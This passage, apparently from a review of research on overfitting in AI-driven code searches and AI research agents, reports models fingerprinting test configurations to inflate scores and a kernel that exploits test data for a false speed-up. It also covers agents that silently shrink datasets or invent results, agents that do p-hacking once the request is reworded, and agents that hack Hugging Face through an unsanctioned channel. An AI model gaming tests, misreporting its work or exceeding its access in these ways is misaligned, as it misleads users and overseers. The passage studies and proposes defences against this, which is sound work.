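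AutoData's design would allow a direct test in which the search uses half of the CORE tasks and researchers check whether the gains are smaller on the other half. This would need more training runs than Meng and colleagues used. CORE scores typically varied by about 0.007 between their runs, so even with all 22 tasks, it would take about eight runs of each of two programs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.01 between them.

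## Evolved programs that recognise their test cases

MetaCurate's filters could not distinguish recordings of the selection runs from recordings of the test runs. Many programs, however, receive an input that identifies the test, such as the problem size. An evolved program can check for that size and run special code when it matches. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) calls this fingerprinting and measures how often it appears when language models try to speed up kernels, which are programs that run on a graphics chip (GPU).

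### A search for faster GPU programs

Gallego used 22 tasks, ten from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography. Each came with a working program and several configurations, which are combinations of settings such as the size of the problem. In each search, one of three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5) tried to make the program faster:

1. The model reads the task, the best program so far and the results of the last attempt, then writes a new version.
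2. The system runs the new version on three visible configurations. The score is zero if any output is wrong. Otherwise it is the geometric mean of the three speeds, each as a fraction of the fastest the chip could manage.
3. The system keeps the new version only if it beats the best score so far. Either way, it reports the speed on each visible configuration to the model.
4. After 10 to 15 rounds, the system runs the best program once on a hidden configuration that played no part in the search.

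Nobody asked the models to game the test. The prompt explained the score and required the program to read its settings when it runs, so that it would work for other values too.

Of the 65 searches, 53 made the program at least 5% faster on the visible configurations. In 16 of those 53 (30%), the gain did not carry over to the hidden configuration. Ten of the 16 final programs were slower there than the starting program, two gave wrong results, and four ran at about the same speed.

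The 30% is imprecise, since sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 20% to 44%. Gallego also used one chip, an Apple M1 Pro, and ran one search for each combination of model and task. When Gallego repeated three of Opus 4.7's searches, one gave nearly the same result and one no longer improved on the starting program. The third again ended about 11% slower on the hidden configuration, but because of a different fingerprint.

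This variation also makes it unwise to rank the three models. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three evolutionary search methods with many seeds and budgets and found that their ranking changed with the budget. On one task, the method that looked worst with one seed was the best with forty.

### Why the gains disappeared

| What went wrong | Programs | Example | Speed-up, visible | Speed-up, hidden |
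|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code tuned only for the visible settings | 9 | Proof step, Opus 4.7 | 8.1× | 0.90× |
| Error in code the search never ran | 2 | Lookup check, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5× | wrong output |
| Method that suits only the visible data | 3 | Bucket sorting, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.9× | 1.02× |
| No room for improvement | 2 | Number transform, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.4× | 1.01× |
| Special code for a leaked hidden setting | 4 (not among the 16) | Hash function, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4× | 15.7× |

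The proof step, part of a cryptographic method, multiplies d tables of numbers together. Every visible configuration had d = 2. Opus 4.7 added the test `if (d == 2u)`, wrote a hand-optimised calculation for that case, and left a general loop for every other value. The hidden configuration had d = 3, so the program ran the loop. This did not break the task description's rule against building settings into the program as constants, because the program read d from its input before testing it.

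In the lookup check, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote separate code for two kinds of modular arithmetic, but the visible configurations used only one. In the code for the other, a constant of about nine billion was off by five. The search never ran that code, so the error had no effect until the hidden test. GPT-5.5 got the constant right on the same task and kept much of its gain. Its speed-up was 46 times on the visible configurations and 27 times on the hidden one.

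In the bucket-sorting program, Gemini 3.1 Pro assigned each bucket to a single worker on the chip, without checking any setting. The visible data spread points evenly over thousands of buckets, but about 38% of the points in the hidden data fell into one bucket, so one worker had to process them while the others waited.

Two of the 16 failures were harmless. Gemini 3.1 Pro sped up a number transform by 40% on the visible configurations, mostly at small sizes. At the hidden size, the starting program already moved data from memory as fast as the chip allowed. Without these two cases, the failure rate falls to 26%.

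Leaked settings inflated the number of gains that carried over to the hidden test. Gallego had mistakenly named the hidden configuration in three task descriptions. One of them gave the exact settings of SHAKE128, a standard hash function, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a branch that ran only when the message length, block size and output length all matched. Four winning programs contained special code for a leaked setting. They passed the hidden test, but for them it no longer measured performance on unfamiliar settings. Only 33 of the 53 gains carried over without such code.

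Gallego recommends searching each program's text for branches that test a setting, which takes seconds. This search finds the explicit fingerprints but would miss the wrong constant. It would also miss a multiplication routine that Opus 4.7 rewrote to use small tables in the chip's fastest memory, because the rewrite added no branch. The visible configurations needed three copies of the routine for each thread, which fitted in that memory. The hidden configuration needed 15, which overflowed it and cut the speed to a third of the starting program's. Opus 4.7 never mentioned the hidden configuration in its recorded reasoning.

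A language model sorted the failures into these types, citing a specific piece of code or measurement for each. A second model, without access to the first one's answers, chose the same type for 15 of 21 programs and agreed on whether the failure was harmless for 18 of 21. The hardest cases to classify were small slowdowns that could be either overfitting or noise.

### Fingerprints and legitimate shortcuts

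Engineers often write a fast version of a program for the sizes they use most. Someone who only needs d = 2 would be right to use Opus 4.7's program, which is eight times as fast in that case. The score is misleading only as a measure of speed on other settings, which the task description also required the program to handle.

In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) treat code written for a particular input size as a legitimate optimisation, but not code that exploits the values in the test data. They had seven language models write kernels for 250 problems. One problem was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. GPT-5.5's kernel checked whether the input had the same dimensions as the test input and, if so, returned it unchanged. The standard test uses only numbers between 0 and 1, so the answer was correct, and the kernel appeared to be 374 times as fast as the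 ordinary version.

Tests with other input sizes would not expose this kernel, because it then computes ReLU properly. *Kernel Contracts* (2026), which describes earlier kernels with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, recommends testing with randomly drawn sizes. Zhang and colleagues instead kept the size and multiplied the numbers by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. The negative numbers exposed the shortcut. However, this check would miss a program that is slow or wrong when d = 3. A thorough hidden test therefore needs both new data in familiar settings and new settings.

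Gallego concludes that selection pressure alone produces fingerprints. The ReLU kernel suggests that a search loop isn't necessary. Zhang and colleagues gave the models no feedback and kept the fastest correct kernel out of five attempts. The prompt included the test inputs, which was enough for GPT-5.5 to write the shortcut. Gallego's experiment didn't include a no-feedback comparison, so it can't show how much the loop added.

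### Removing the leak from the task description

Gallego ran a controlled experiment on the three task descriptions that leaked the hidden configuration. For each one, each model searched once with the original description and once with a version that left out the configuration, which gave nine pairs of searches. Everything else, including the tests, stayed the same.

Four of the nine winning programs contained special code for the hidden configuration with the leak, but none of those four did without it. The numbers are small, but the code supports the explanation, because the unusual constants from the leaked descriptions never appeared in programs when the descriptions omitted them.

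Seven of the nine programs passed the hidden test with the leak, and eight passed without it. In the hash-function task, the hidden case used the same core calculation as the visible ones, so general code was fast enough without a special branch. The leak mattered in a task from lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods, because the hidden case used a different modulus (the number that remainders are taken from) and so needed different arithmetic. On that hidden case, GPT-5.5's program ran at 2.3 times the starting program's speed with the leak and 0.68 times without it. The other two models did worse on this task with the leak, which shows how much single runs vary.

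One program still included special code for the hidden case after Gallego had removed the leak. The task involved chains of hashes, and the hidden case used a 32-byte hash, which is a standard length. GPT-5.5 wrote code for several standard lengths without being told which one the test would use. It tuned all of them well, so its gain was real, but the result shows that a model can guess a hidden case that comes from a published standard.

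### How much a search can learn from feedback

The Ladder and Thresholdout protect a holdout by limiting what the analyst learns from it. Gallego applies the same idea to program searches by counting feedback in bits. If the system reveals only whether it kept the new version, each round gives one bit.

After k bits of feedback, there are at most 2^k possible sequences of replies. Each sequence leads to one next program, once the model's random choices are fixed. Counting the programs along the way, the search could reach at most 2^(k+1) programs, and this list exists before anyone draws the test configurations. Suppose these are N independent draws and scores can vary over a range B. For any one program on the list, the chance that its measured score exceeds its true score by more than r is at most e^(−2Nr²/B²). Multiplying by 2^(k+1), setting the result equal to a small probability β and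 solving for r gives

r = B × √{[(k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)] / (2N)}.

With probability at least 1 − β, no program in the search has a measured score more than r above its true score. Gallego calls r the certificate radius. The table lists r for a search of ten rounds with β = 5%.

| Feedback in ten rounds | Bits (k) | Radius with 3 configurations | Configurations needed for a radius of 0.1 × B |
|---|---|---|---|
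| None | 0 | 0.78 × B | about 185 |
| Kept or rejected | 10 | 1.33 × B | about 530 |
| Three 64-bit speeds per round | 1,920 | 14.9 × B | about 67,000 |

A radius above B gives no guarantee, since a score can't be wrong by more than the whole range. Gallego's searches are in the bottom row. The top row shows that three configurations would be too few even without feedback. The formula also assumes that the configurations are drawn at random from those the program will encounter in use, but Gallego chose them by hand.

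Unlike the penalties and bounds for evolved event filters, the formula does not include the program's length. It covers a program of any length if the search gained little information about the test cases while producing it. *VERSE* (2026) uses the same argument for a system that rewrites its own optimising code as well as the code around a language model.

### Why programs can reach the worst case

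The formula gives only an upper limit, but Gallego also proves that a search can come within a constant factor of it. If there are 12 equally common types of configuration, a test of 48 configurations drawn at random may happen to contain five of type 1 and three of type 2. A program that is faster on type 1 and slower by the same amount on type 2 has the same true average as an ordinary program, but it scores higher on this test.

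A single comparison with the ordinary program shows which of the two types is more common in the test. After six comparisons, one for each pair of types, the search can build a program that favours the more common type in every pair. Gallego proves that this can inflate the score by at least 3 points out of 100 on average, and in simulations it rose by about 14 points. The true score does not change. Gallego also checked the proofs by computer.

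The random-answer attack on leaderboards works in a similar way. A program can produce the same effect with an ordinary `if` statement, because it receives its settings as input. The kernel searches made this even easier, because their three visible configurations never changed and the models received the speed on each one. The models therefore did not have to infer which settings the test favoured.

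Most searches stay far from this worst case. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had agents develop machine-learning models for eight datasets. The agents did at least as well when they learned only whether each new model beat the best so far as they did with full scores. The validation sets had at least 5,000 items, and the agents could not see them.

Bertran and colleagues also tightened the bound by counting only the possible positions of the improvements, because most attempts fail. With 50 attempts, seven improvements and 5,000 items, the final accuracy is within 4.7 percentage points of the true accuracy at 95% confidence. One-bit feedback may therefore hinder a search only slightly while making its result much easier to trust. But with three configurations that a program can identify, even one bit per round is too much for a useful guarantee.

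### Hidden cases that a model cannot guess

A fingerprint of this kind works only when the test case has the particular value the program checks for. Hiding the modulus in the lattice-cryptography task would do little to stop this, because only a handful of values are in standard use and a program can contain a branch for each. If the task instead hid the problem size and drew it from 100,000 possible values, a branch for any one size would almost never match.

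Gallego puts a limit on what such bets can gain. If a program names at most L values, no value has a probability above μ, and the program can shift its score by at most σ on a named value, then the average inflation on N test cases is at most

2σL√(μ/N).

With 128 named values, 2,048 test cases and sizes drawn from 100,000 possibilities, the attack can gain at most 0.018σ. In simulations where the program could name every possible value, the attack gained about 0.14σ, or about eight times as much.

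In two physics simulations from the kernel searches, GPT-5.5 wrote fast code for grid sizes that are powers of two, such as 256, because "the benchmark sizes are already known". The hidden grids were 192 and 1,536 points wide, which are not powers of two, so both ran on the neglected general code and the gains disappeared. Hidden grids 512 points wide might not have exposed the problem if the model had guessed that size too.

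Unguessable values don't prevent every kind of overfitting. A program can branch on a range, for example by using one method for all sizes below 1,000. In one of Gallego's simulations, an attack that divided the values into ranges gained more than 40 times as much as one that targeted single values. Testing an unusual size also wouldn't have exposed the bucket-sorting program, which failed because the data changed. A hidden test therefore has to vary the data as well as the size.

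A hidden test also has to measure the outcome that matters. Gallego found nine programs that had been tuned only for the visible settings. All nine gave correct results on the hidden configuration, but eight were slower than the starting program. A hidden test that checked only for correct output would have passed all of them.

### When a larger pool gives a worse winner

A search can also favour bad programs without repeated feedback. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) asked GLM-4.7 language model agents to write programs that find motifs, short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. The search used a proxy score from 15 test items. Smith later measured the programs' AUC on a 53-item benchmark.

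In one run, the benchmark score rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699, while the proxy score kept rising. Smith also ran several existing systems for evolving code on the same task. Programs from the end of those runs had proxy scores near 1 but scored 0.58 to 0.60 on the benchmark or found no motifs in real data.

To check whether repeated feedback was responsible, Smith collected two pools of programs, each program written by an agent in a single attempt. Smith repeatedly drew N programs from a pool, picked the one with the best proxy score, and looked up its benchmark score. In the first pool, of 114 programs, the selected program's benchmark score fell as N grew. In the second, of 83 programs scored on the benchmark, the selected program's score rose and then levelled off.

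Luck alone would not normally produce such a fall. If every proxy score were the true score plus the same kind of bell-shaped noise, drawing more programs would inflate the winner's proxy score, but its true score would still tend to be at least as high as before. In the first pool, the program with the highest proxy score did badly on the benchmark. A larger draw is more likely to include that program, which is always selected when it is drawn. The second pool happened to contain no such program. The result shows that a larger pool can do harm, but one bad program in one pool is little evidence of how often this happens.

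The proxy also exaggerated how much repeated feedback helped. In the simplest loop, the agent saw only the task, the scoring interface, a starting program and its last attempt. This loop's average proxy score was 0.891, while picking the best of 15 single attempts would give about 0.846. But on the benchmark, the best program from the loop scored 0.874 and the best single attempt scored 0.876. Smith picked both by their benchmark scores, so luck probably inflates these numbers too. The highest benchmark score in the study was 0.882, but two repeat runs with the same setup scored only 0.805 and 0.702.

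### Google's advice for AlphaEvolve users

AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which language models evolve code to raise a score that the user's own software calculates. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recommends several checks on the evolved code:

- Keep the scoring code in a separate file that the language model can't see.
- Use fixed random seeds, and run each program twice on the same input to check that the output is the same.
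- Be suspicious of a program that finishes in microseconds, because it may contain stored answers.
- Test the winners on held-out data after the search.

The time check would catch the ReLU kernel if returning the input took only microseconds, but not the program with the special code for d = 2, which still does the calculation. Running a program twice on the same input would catch neither. Fixed seeds make scores repeatable, but every round then uses the same test cases, which a program can evolve to recognise. A user could instead draw new cases for each round and run both the current best program and the new version on them, though this requires running the best program again each time.

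The held-out test is the check most likely to expose code that recognises its test cases, but only if the user picks cases the model can't guess and measures speed as well as correctness. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* similarly suggests guiding the search with a score that takes little compute and confirming the winners with one that takes more.

Google's pages give different advice on how to score programs that give wrong answers. *Quantify the optimization target* treats correctness as a strict requirement and calls this the main defence against gaming. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit because it helps the search find a correct program sooner. For example, a program that passes four of five tests scores 0.8. Partial credit also reveals more about the tests, since a score out of five carries up to 2.6 bits, compared with one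 bit for pass or fail.

Google Cloud's *Experimentation best practices* suggests trying from about 100 programs to several thousand. By Gallego's formula, guaranteeing a score to within a tenth of its range over 1,000 rounds of feedback would take about 35,000 independent test cases at one bit per round, and about 90,000 at 2.6 bits. Few users will have that many, but most can keep the detailed feedback if they treat the search score only as a guide and judge the winning program on new cases.

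### Keeping the hidden cases hidden

Moving the scoring code to another file helps only if the agent can't open that file. Agents can also break into systems they have no permission to use. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the AI platform Hugging Face. Accidental leaks can also spoil a holdout or a comparison. In Smith's study, a temporary leak let two agents read the leaderboard and submit copies of an earlier winning program. Smith deleted all 36 runs from that period.

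Bertran and colleagues let agents read the validation data and instructed them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 points where an agent had improved its best score, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on a separate holdout.

They could detect this overfitting by asking another agent to rebuild the model from a very short description, without access to the validation data. A few words can describe an ordinary method, such as a network design and training schedule, but not a model's adjustments to individual validation items. The check caught every case of overfitting and wrongly flagged 9% of the other results.

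## AI research systems that choose benchmarks, analyses and the run to report

In the kernel and motif searches, a person chose the score that the evolved programs had to raise. AI research systems may themselves choose the benchmark, the metric, the statistical model and which of their experiments to write up.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems of this kind, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. In both, language models plan experiments, write and run the code, and draft a paper. Luo and colleagues invented a task so that the models could not know from their training data which benchmarks were popular or which methods worked. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the right answer is "accept" or "reject". For example, a rule might accept a row only if it has exactly three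 triangles and its fourth shape is red.

### Benchmarks, metrics and missing data

Luo and colleagues made 20 benchmarks from this task, each harder than the one before, and gave them random five-letter names. They asked each system to pick four from a list. They shuffled the list each time and included an invented "best earlier score" for each benchmark, with higher scores for easier benchmarks.

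Agent Laboratory picked benchmarks in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list. Picking at random would produce those four about once in 4,845 runs. Removing the earlier scores from the prompt lowered the share only slightly, to 79.6%. Choosing by position is careless, but it favours neither easy nor hard benchmarks when the list is shuffled. It would bias the results if a user listed the benchmarks from easiest to hardest.

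The AI Scientist v2 chose benchmarks from the easiest of five difficulty levels 47.1% of the time when it was given earlier benchmark scores. Without the scores, it did so 18.0% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. Easy benchmarks produce high accuracies, but a high earlier score is harder to beat, so it isn't clear that these choices would make a new method look better than its rivals. The system chose before running any experiments, so it could not have been picking benchmarks on which its own method had done well. Only 350 of the 1,000 research plans that included the scores named their benchmarks.

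To test how AI research systems choose metrics, Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable versions of accuracy. One gave more weight to rows with many different shapes, the other to rows with many different colours. They corrupted some test labels so that one version gave a lower score than the other. When the prompt listed the shape version first, Agent Laboratory reported only that version in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it gave the lower score. When the prompt listed the colour version first, Agent Laboratory reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it reported only the shape version, which gave the higher score in those runs, but three cases in ten could easily be chance. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither version in 16 of 40 runs and used measures such as training loss instead.

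Luo and colleagues found no deliberate misuse of metrics, though ten runs per setting would not reveal an occasional bias. They also found no peeking at test data during training. They tested for this by flipping 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that a model that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 80% or 70%. Six of the 40 runs reported higher scores, including three of 100%. The code showed that the systems had instead used only part of the data or made up a dataset, and the finished papers did not always mention this.

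*Beyond Execution* (Yu et al., 2026) describes other research agents that silently shrink datasets, cut training short, or replace a failed component with one that looks up the answers. The code runs and the agent's paper reads normally, but the experiment it describes is not the one the agent ran.

### Selecting a run by its test score

Both systems try several experiments and use a language model to judge which is most promising. That model's input also includes the test scores, so the test set is no longer a true holdout.

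To find out whether the test scores influenced the systems' choices, Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects. Within each set, the candidates ranked in the same order in training, validation and testing. The researchers then reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate that was best in training and validation had the worst test score. Each system judged both the original and reversed versions of every set ten times each.

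| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, real scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, real scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

A judge that ignored test scores would have chosen the same way both times. The reversal is an extreme manipulation, and a careful researcher might also suspect a bug and reject a candidate with excellent validation results but a terrible test result. That researcher would also be using the test set for selection.

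The experiment shows that test scores affect the choice, but not how much this inflates the published result. With Luo and colleagues' 10,000 test items, the inflation from luck would be small. If five candidates each have a true accuracy of 80%, their measured scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, and the highest of the five will on average be about half a point too high. With 200 test items, the same choice would add about 3.3 points.

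The judging model's access to test scores is the easiest fault in these systems to repair. The developer can remove the scores from everything the model reads, including program output, plots and draft text. This works regardless of how capable or well aligned the model is, so it also applies to models newer than the ones these two systems used. It does not stop a person from running the whole system 20 times and submitting the best paper.

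### Auditing the logs as well as the paper

Reviewers usually see only the finished paper. Luo and colleagues used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for four faults: poorly chosen benchmarks, leakage, misused metrics, and selection by test score. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. Given only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, which is close to chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time, catching 78% of the faulty projects but also flagging 30% of the sound ones.

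That false-positive rate would be a serious problem in practice, where fewer than half of papers may have a given fault. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers and 100 of them have the fault. The audit would flag about 78 of those and about 270 sound papers, so fewer than one flag in four would be correct. Reviewers could use the audit to decide where to look first, but not to justify rejecting a paper.

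The gain was largest for leakage, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80%. However, the systems had not leaked test data, so Luo and colleagues planted this fault by editing the code and logs. A fault that arises naturally may leave fainter traces, or none if the system never logs the relevant step. The auditor also received the logs and code together, so we can't tell which helped more. Luo and colleagues' recommendation that journals and conferences require both is still reasonable, since an auditor with neither did no better than guessing.

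### Requests that a model refuses, and rewordings that it accepts

People also use AI agents to analyse existing data, and the user may want a particular answer. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a significant P-value, then reporting it as if it were the only one. In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would do this on request. They gave two coding agents, running Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex, the data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. They wrote eight prompts, combining two descriptions of the research with four levels of pressure to find an effect, and ran 640 sessions, about ten for each combination of agent, study and prompt.

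Balani and Panda (2026) report in *Reporting Under Pressure* that the estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts and under an outright request for significant results, which the agents refused as scientific misconduct. The agents' behaviour changed when a prompt presented the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty. The prompt asked them to estimate an upper bound on the effect by exploring alternative approaches and reporting the most significant one. According to the documentation for *p-hacking-skills*, a PyPI tool for auditing such searches, both agents then wrote loops that ran through combinations of settings and ranked the results by significance. The estimates rose most in the studies whose design left the most choices open.

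A refusal that depends on wording is weak protection, because a user can accidentally phrase the request in a way the agent accepts. A researcher may also have a good reason to want an upper bound. The tool's documentation therefore recommends that an agent carry out the request but label the result as the maximum of a search, report the whole search, and state that the selected P-value is not an ordinary P-value.

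In its own example, the tool's author generated data with no effect and had the program try 1,000 of 25,920 defensible analyses. The most significant result had P = 0.001. The program then repeated the search on 200 other datasets with no effect and found a result at least as significant in 64% of them, so the corrected P-value is 0.64. Holländer and colleagues used the same method on tumour data. A shorter search, of about 25 analyses, changed one choice at a time and stopped at the first significant result. It reported an effect in 64% of datasets that had none.

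Pressure in a prompt can also lead a model to find too little. Balani and Panda gave a language model one fixed summary of results for each of four kinds of data and asked it to interpret them under four kinds of prompt. When the data contained a clear effect and the prompt demanded brutal criticism, 29 of 30 responses wrongly cast doubt on the effect, compared with none after a neutral prompt. The critical prompt had told the model to look only for weaknesses, so this result partly reflects the model following instructions. When a study was too small to settle the question and the prompt urged the model to find something significant, all 30 responses were wrong, mostly because they stated too confidently that there was no effect. A second language model judged the responses, and each kind of data was represented by a single summary, so the error rates may not carry over to other studies.

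### One dataset, many AI analysts

Asher and colleagues' agents gave stable results under ordinary prompts, but Miao and colleagues got opposing results just by giving agents opposing beliefs. Miao and colleagues' setup probably explains much of the difference, because fitting 100 models before choosing one gave an agent's beliefs many opportunities to influence the outcome.

When 42 human teams analysed the same survey data on immigration and support for the welfare state, the average estimated effect differed by 0.028 between teams that favoured immigration and teams that opposed it. The gap for Miao and colleagues' agents was 0.020, or 72% of the human gap. With the immigration figures shuffled, the gap was 0.008. The gap in the Z-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) was much larger for the agents than for the human teams, at 5.7 compared with 0.6.

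According to the logs, both kinds of agent started with a simple model that pooled all the countries and found a small negative effect of immigration on support for welfare. An agent told to oppose immigration recorded this as a consistent finding, but one told to favour it wrote that differences between countries had probably distorted the result, and decided to compare each country only with itself over time. Either response would look sensible in a published paper.

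*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* covers a wider range of prompts. Four language models tested three hypotheses, including whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Of 29 human teams that had studied the same referee data, 20 found significant evidence of bias. The AI analysts all had to estimate the same quantity, but their prompts ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to openly encouraging p-hacking. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between those two extremes by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Prompts that merely called the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference, as in Asher and colleagues' experiment.

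An AI auditor in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* read the full transcript of each of the 4,946 runs and rejected a third of them, some because the agent had invented its results. It rejected more than half of the runs whose prompts asked for confirmation, compared with 21% to 23% of the others. The reviewers in Miao and colleagues' study saw only a summary of each analysis, and they passed both sides equally often. Access to full transcripts may explain the difference, although a prompt that encourages p-hacking also produces cruder faults for an auditor to find. In both studies, the analyses that passed screening still disagreed about the direction of the effect.

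Results also depend on which model does the analysis. In a pilot study for *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), AI analysts disagreed about as much as human teams do, mainly because different models consistently preferred different measures. Several runs of one model would therefore understate the disagreement. They would also miss some analyses that people try, because all the agents explored a narrower range than people did. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, also found that the spread of results from AI models differed from that of 164 human teams given the same task.

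### Reporting the whole distribution

If one dataset supports many defensible answers, a researcher can report all of them. Miao and colleagues pooled the models their agents had fitted to the immigration data, including those from a third group of agents with no stated belief. After a review for major errors, 4,392 analyses remained. The estimated effect was negative in 71% of these and positive in the rest.

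The choices behind each analysis largely determined whether its result was positive or negative. Analyses that measured immigration by the number of immigrants already living in a country had about a ninth of the usual odds of a positive result. Those that counted new arrivals had about five times the usual odds, and the agents told to favour immigration used that measure more often. A classifier given a description of the choices and the sample, but not the estimate, distinguished positive from negative analyses with an AUC of 0.92.

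To place a single published result within such a collection, Miao and colleagues define the m-value. For a reported result t,

m = 2 × min{share of analyses with a result ≤ t, share of analyses with a result ≥ t}.

The m-value describes how unusual a result is among other analyses of the same data, which a P-value does not. One human team reported a strong negative effect with a Z-statistic of −12.2, overwhelming evidence by the usual standard. Its m-value was 0.03, so only about 1.5% of the agents' analyses were at least that negative.

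If the human results had been typical of the agents' collection, 5% of them would have had an m-value below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5%. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for humans and 17% for the agents. Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of selective reporting, but it could also reflect differences in method. About 20% of the human analyses used a type of model that appears nowhere in the agents' collection, and such a model can give an extreme result even if nobody chose it for that reason.

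The m-value also depends on who draws up the collection. A version rebuilt with a different agent and model agreed with the original on 93% of the classifications at the 0.05 level, but the researchers had given both sets of agents the same seven kinds of choice to vary. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that when agents could analyse data freely, about a third of 1,120 recovered items did not fit the fixed list of choices used to classify them, and at least one such decision changed a conclusion.

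The share of analyses in the collection that reach an answer also doesn't measure whether that answer is right. If 71% of analyses find a negative effect, they may all share a flaw, and an expert's unusual analysis may be the only one that avoids it. The distribution is most useful for exposing false precision. On the immigration question, the middle 95% of the agents' estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. Producing this distribution cost about $100, so a journal could reasonably ask for one. A researcher could still rerun the agents with different prompts until the distribution looked favourable, which is why *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* also calls for authors to disclose their prompts. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes committing to an analysis before the model that will run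 it exists.

### A search with a locked score and a late holdout

When the aim is prediction, a stricter arrangement is possible. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, had a coding agent look for better ways to combine 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. A plain average of such forecasts is notoriously hard to beat. The agent worked with four files:

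- written instructions, which state the goal and the rules;
- a scoring program, which the agent may not change and which gives the forecasting method only data from before each forecast date;
- one script containing the method, the only file the agent may edit;
- a log of every version tried, with its score and whether the agent kept it.

This arrangement would have prevented several of the faults that Luo and colleagues found. An agent can't shrink the dataset or swap the metric if a locked program loads the data and calculates the score. The researcher has to choose the dataset and metric in advance, so the agent can't pick an easy benchmark either. The log serves the same purpose as the trial ledger in Gençay's trading experiments.

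Shin ran three separate searches, totaling 661 experiments, on forecasts made up to 2016. Shin assembled the 2017 to 2025 data only after the searches had ended, and scored each winning method on that data once. The table gives each method's typical error relative to the plain average, so a number below 1 is an improvement.

| Method | Experiments | Error, search data | Error, 2017–2025 | Error, 2017–2025 without 2020 |
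|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Search 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Search 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |
| Best average of up to six forecasters (earlier study) | – | 0.954 | 0.974 | 0.932 |

All three winners looked excellent on the search data but did worse on later data. The second search had appeared to cut the error by 49%, but the later reduction was 19%. The third method had looked better than the first on the search data, but it later did worse than the plain average. Without the later data, a reader could not have told these two methods apart.

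The holdout is weaker evidence that the other two methods work. It contains only 36 quarters, and neither improvement is statistically significant (P = 0.18 and 0.13). If each of three useless methods had an even chance of beating the average, at least two of them would do so half the time. As Shin acknowledges, the language model's training data may also have included information about the economy after 2016. Gençay's trading experiments have the same possible leak.

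The agent also drifted from its task. It was told to find a rule for tuning one particular method and not to combine that method with others, but it was also encouraged to try radical ideas if progress stalled. The second search, which was the most successful, ended up ranking the forecasters and correcting their biases. A locked program can restrict which file the agent edits, but it can't enforce limits that are only stated in the instructions. The log at least records when each search left the original method and what it tried next.

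### Why a holdout cannot confirm a cause

Shin could check the forecasts once the growth figures were available. Held-out data doesn't contain the right answer for a causal claim about immigration and attitudes to welfare, because nobody can observe the attitudes a country would have had with fewer immigrants.

Suppose that smoking raises the risk of a disease and coffee has no effect on it. Suppose also that a quarter of people smoke, that 60% of smokers and 30% of nonsmokers drink coffee, and that 20% of smokers and 5% of nonsmokers have the disease. Then 11% of coffee drinkers have the disease, compared with 7.4% of people who don't drink coffee. An agent that finds this difference in one half of a survey will find it again in the held-out half, because coffee drinkers there are also more likely to smoke. The held-out half correctly confirms that coffee drinking predicts the disease, but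 it can't show whether giving up coffee would help.

The same applies to much of the disagreement over immigration. Counting resident immigrants and counting new arrivals can both give stable results, so a holdout might confirm both of the opposing conclusions. It could remove only the part of the gap that comes from chance, and only if the researchers split the data properly. The survey covers about 152,000 people but only about 107 combinations of country and year, and everyone in a combination shares the same immigration figures. If the researchers held out a random half of the respondents, both halves would contain the same countries and years, and therefore the same coincidences. To avoid this, they would have to hold out whole countries or whole years.

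Fa and Culjak note that a significant result on a single dataset is not verification. A randomised trial would settle the coffee question because it would break the link between coffee and smoking. Without one, researchers have to look for other explanations and test them. In this example, 5% of non-smokers have the disease whether or not they drink coffee, so looking at non-smokers separately would expose the error. An agent could run that comparison in seconds, but only if the survey had included a question about smoking.

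## Preregistering a procedure that was tuned or evolved

In the coffee example, a researcher can write down the claim and the comparison among non-smokers before the survey begins. Someone who asks an agent to find a better forecasting method can't write down the method before the search, because the agent hasn't found it yet. They can still preregister part of the work, and what the result proves depends on which part.

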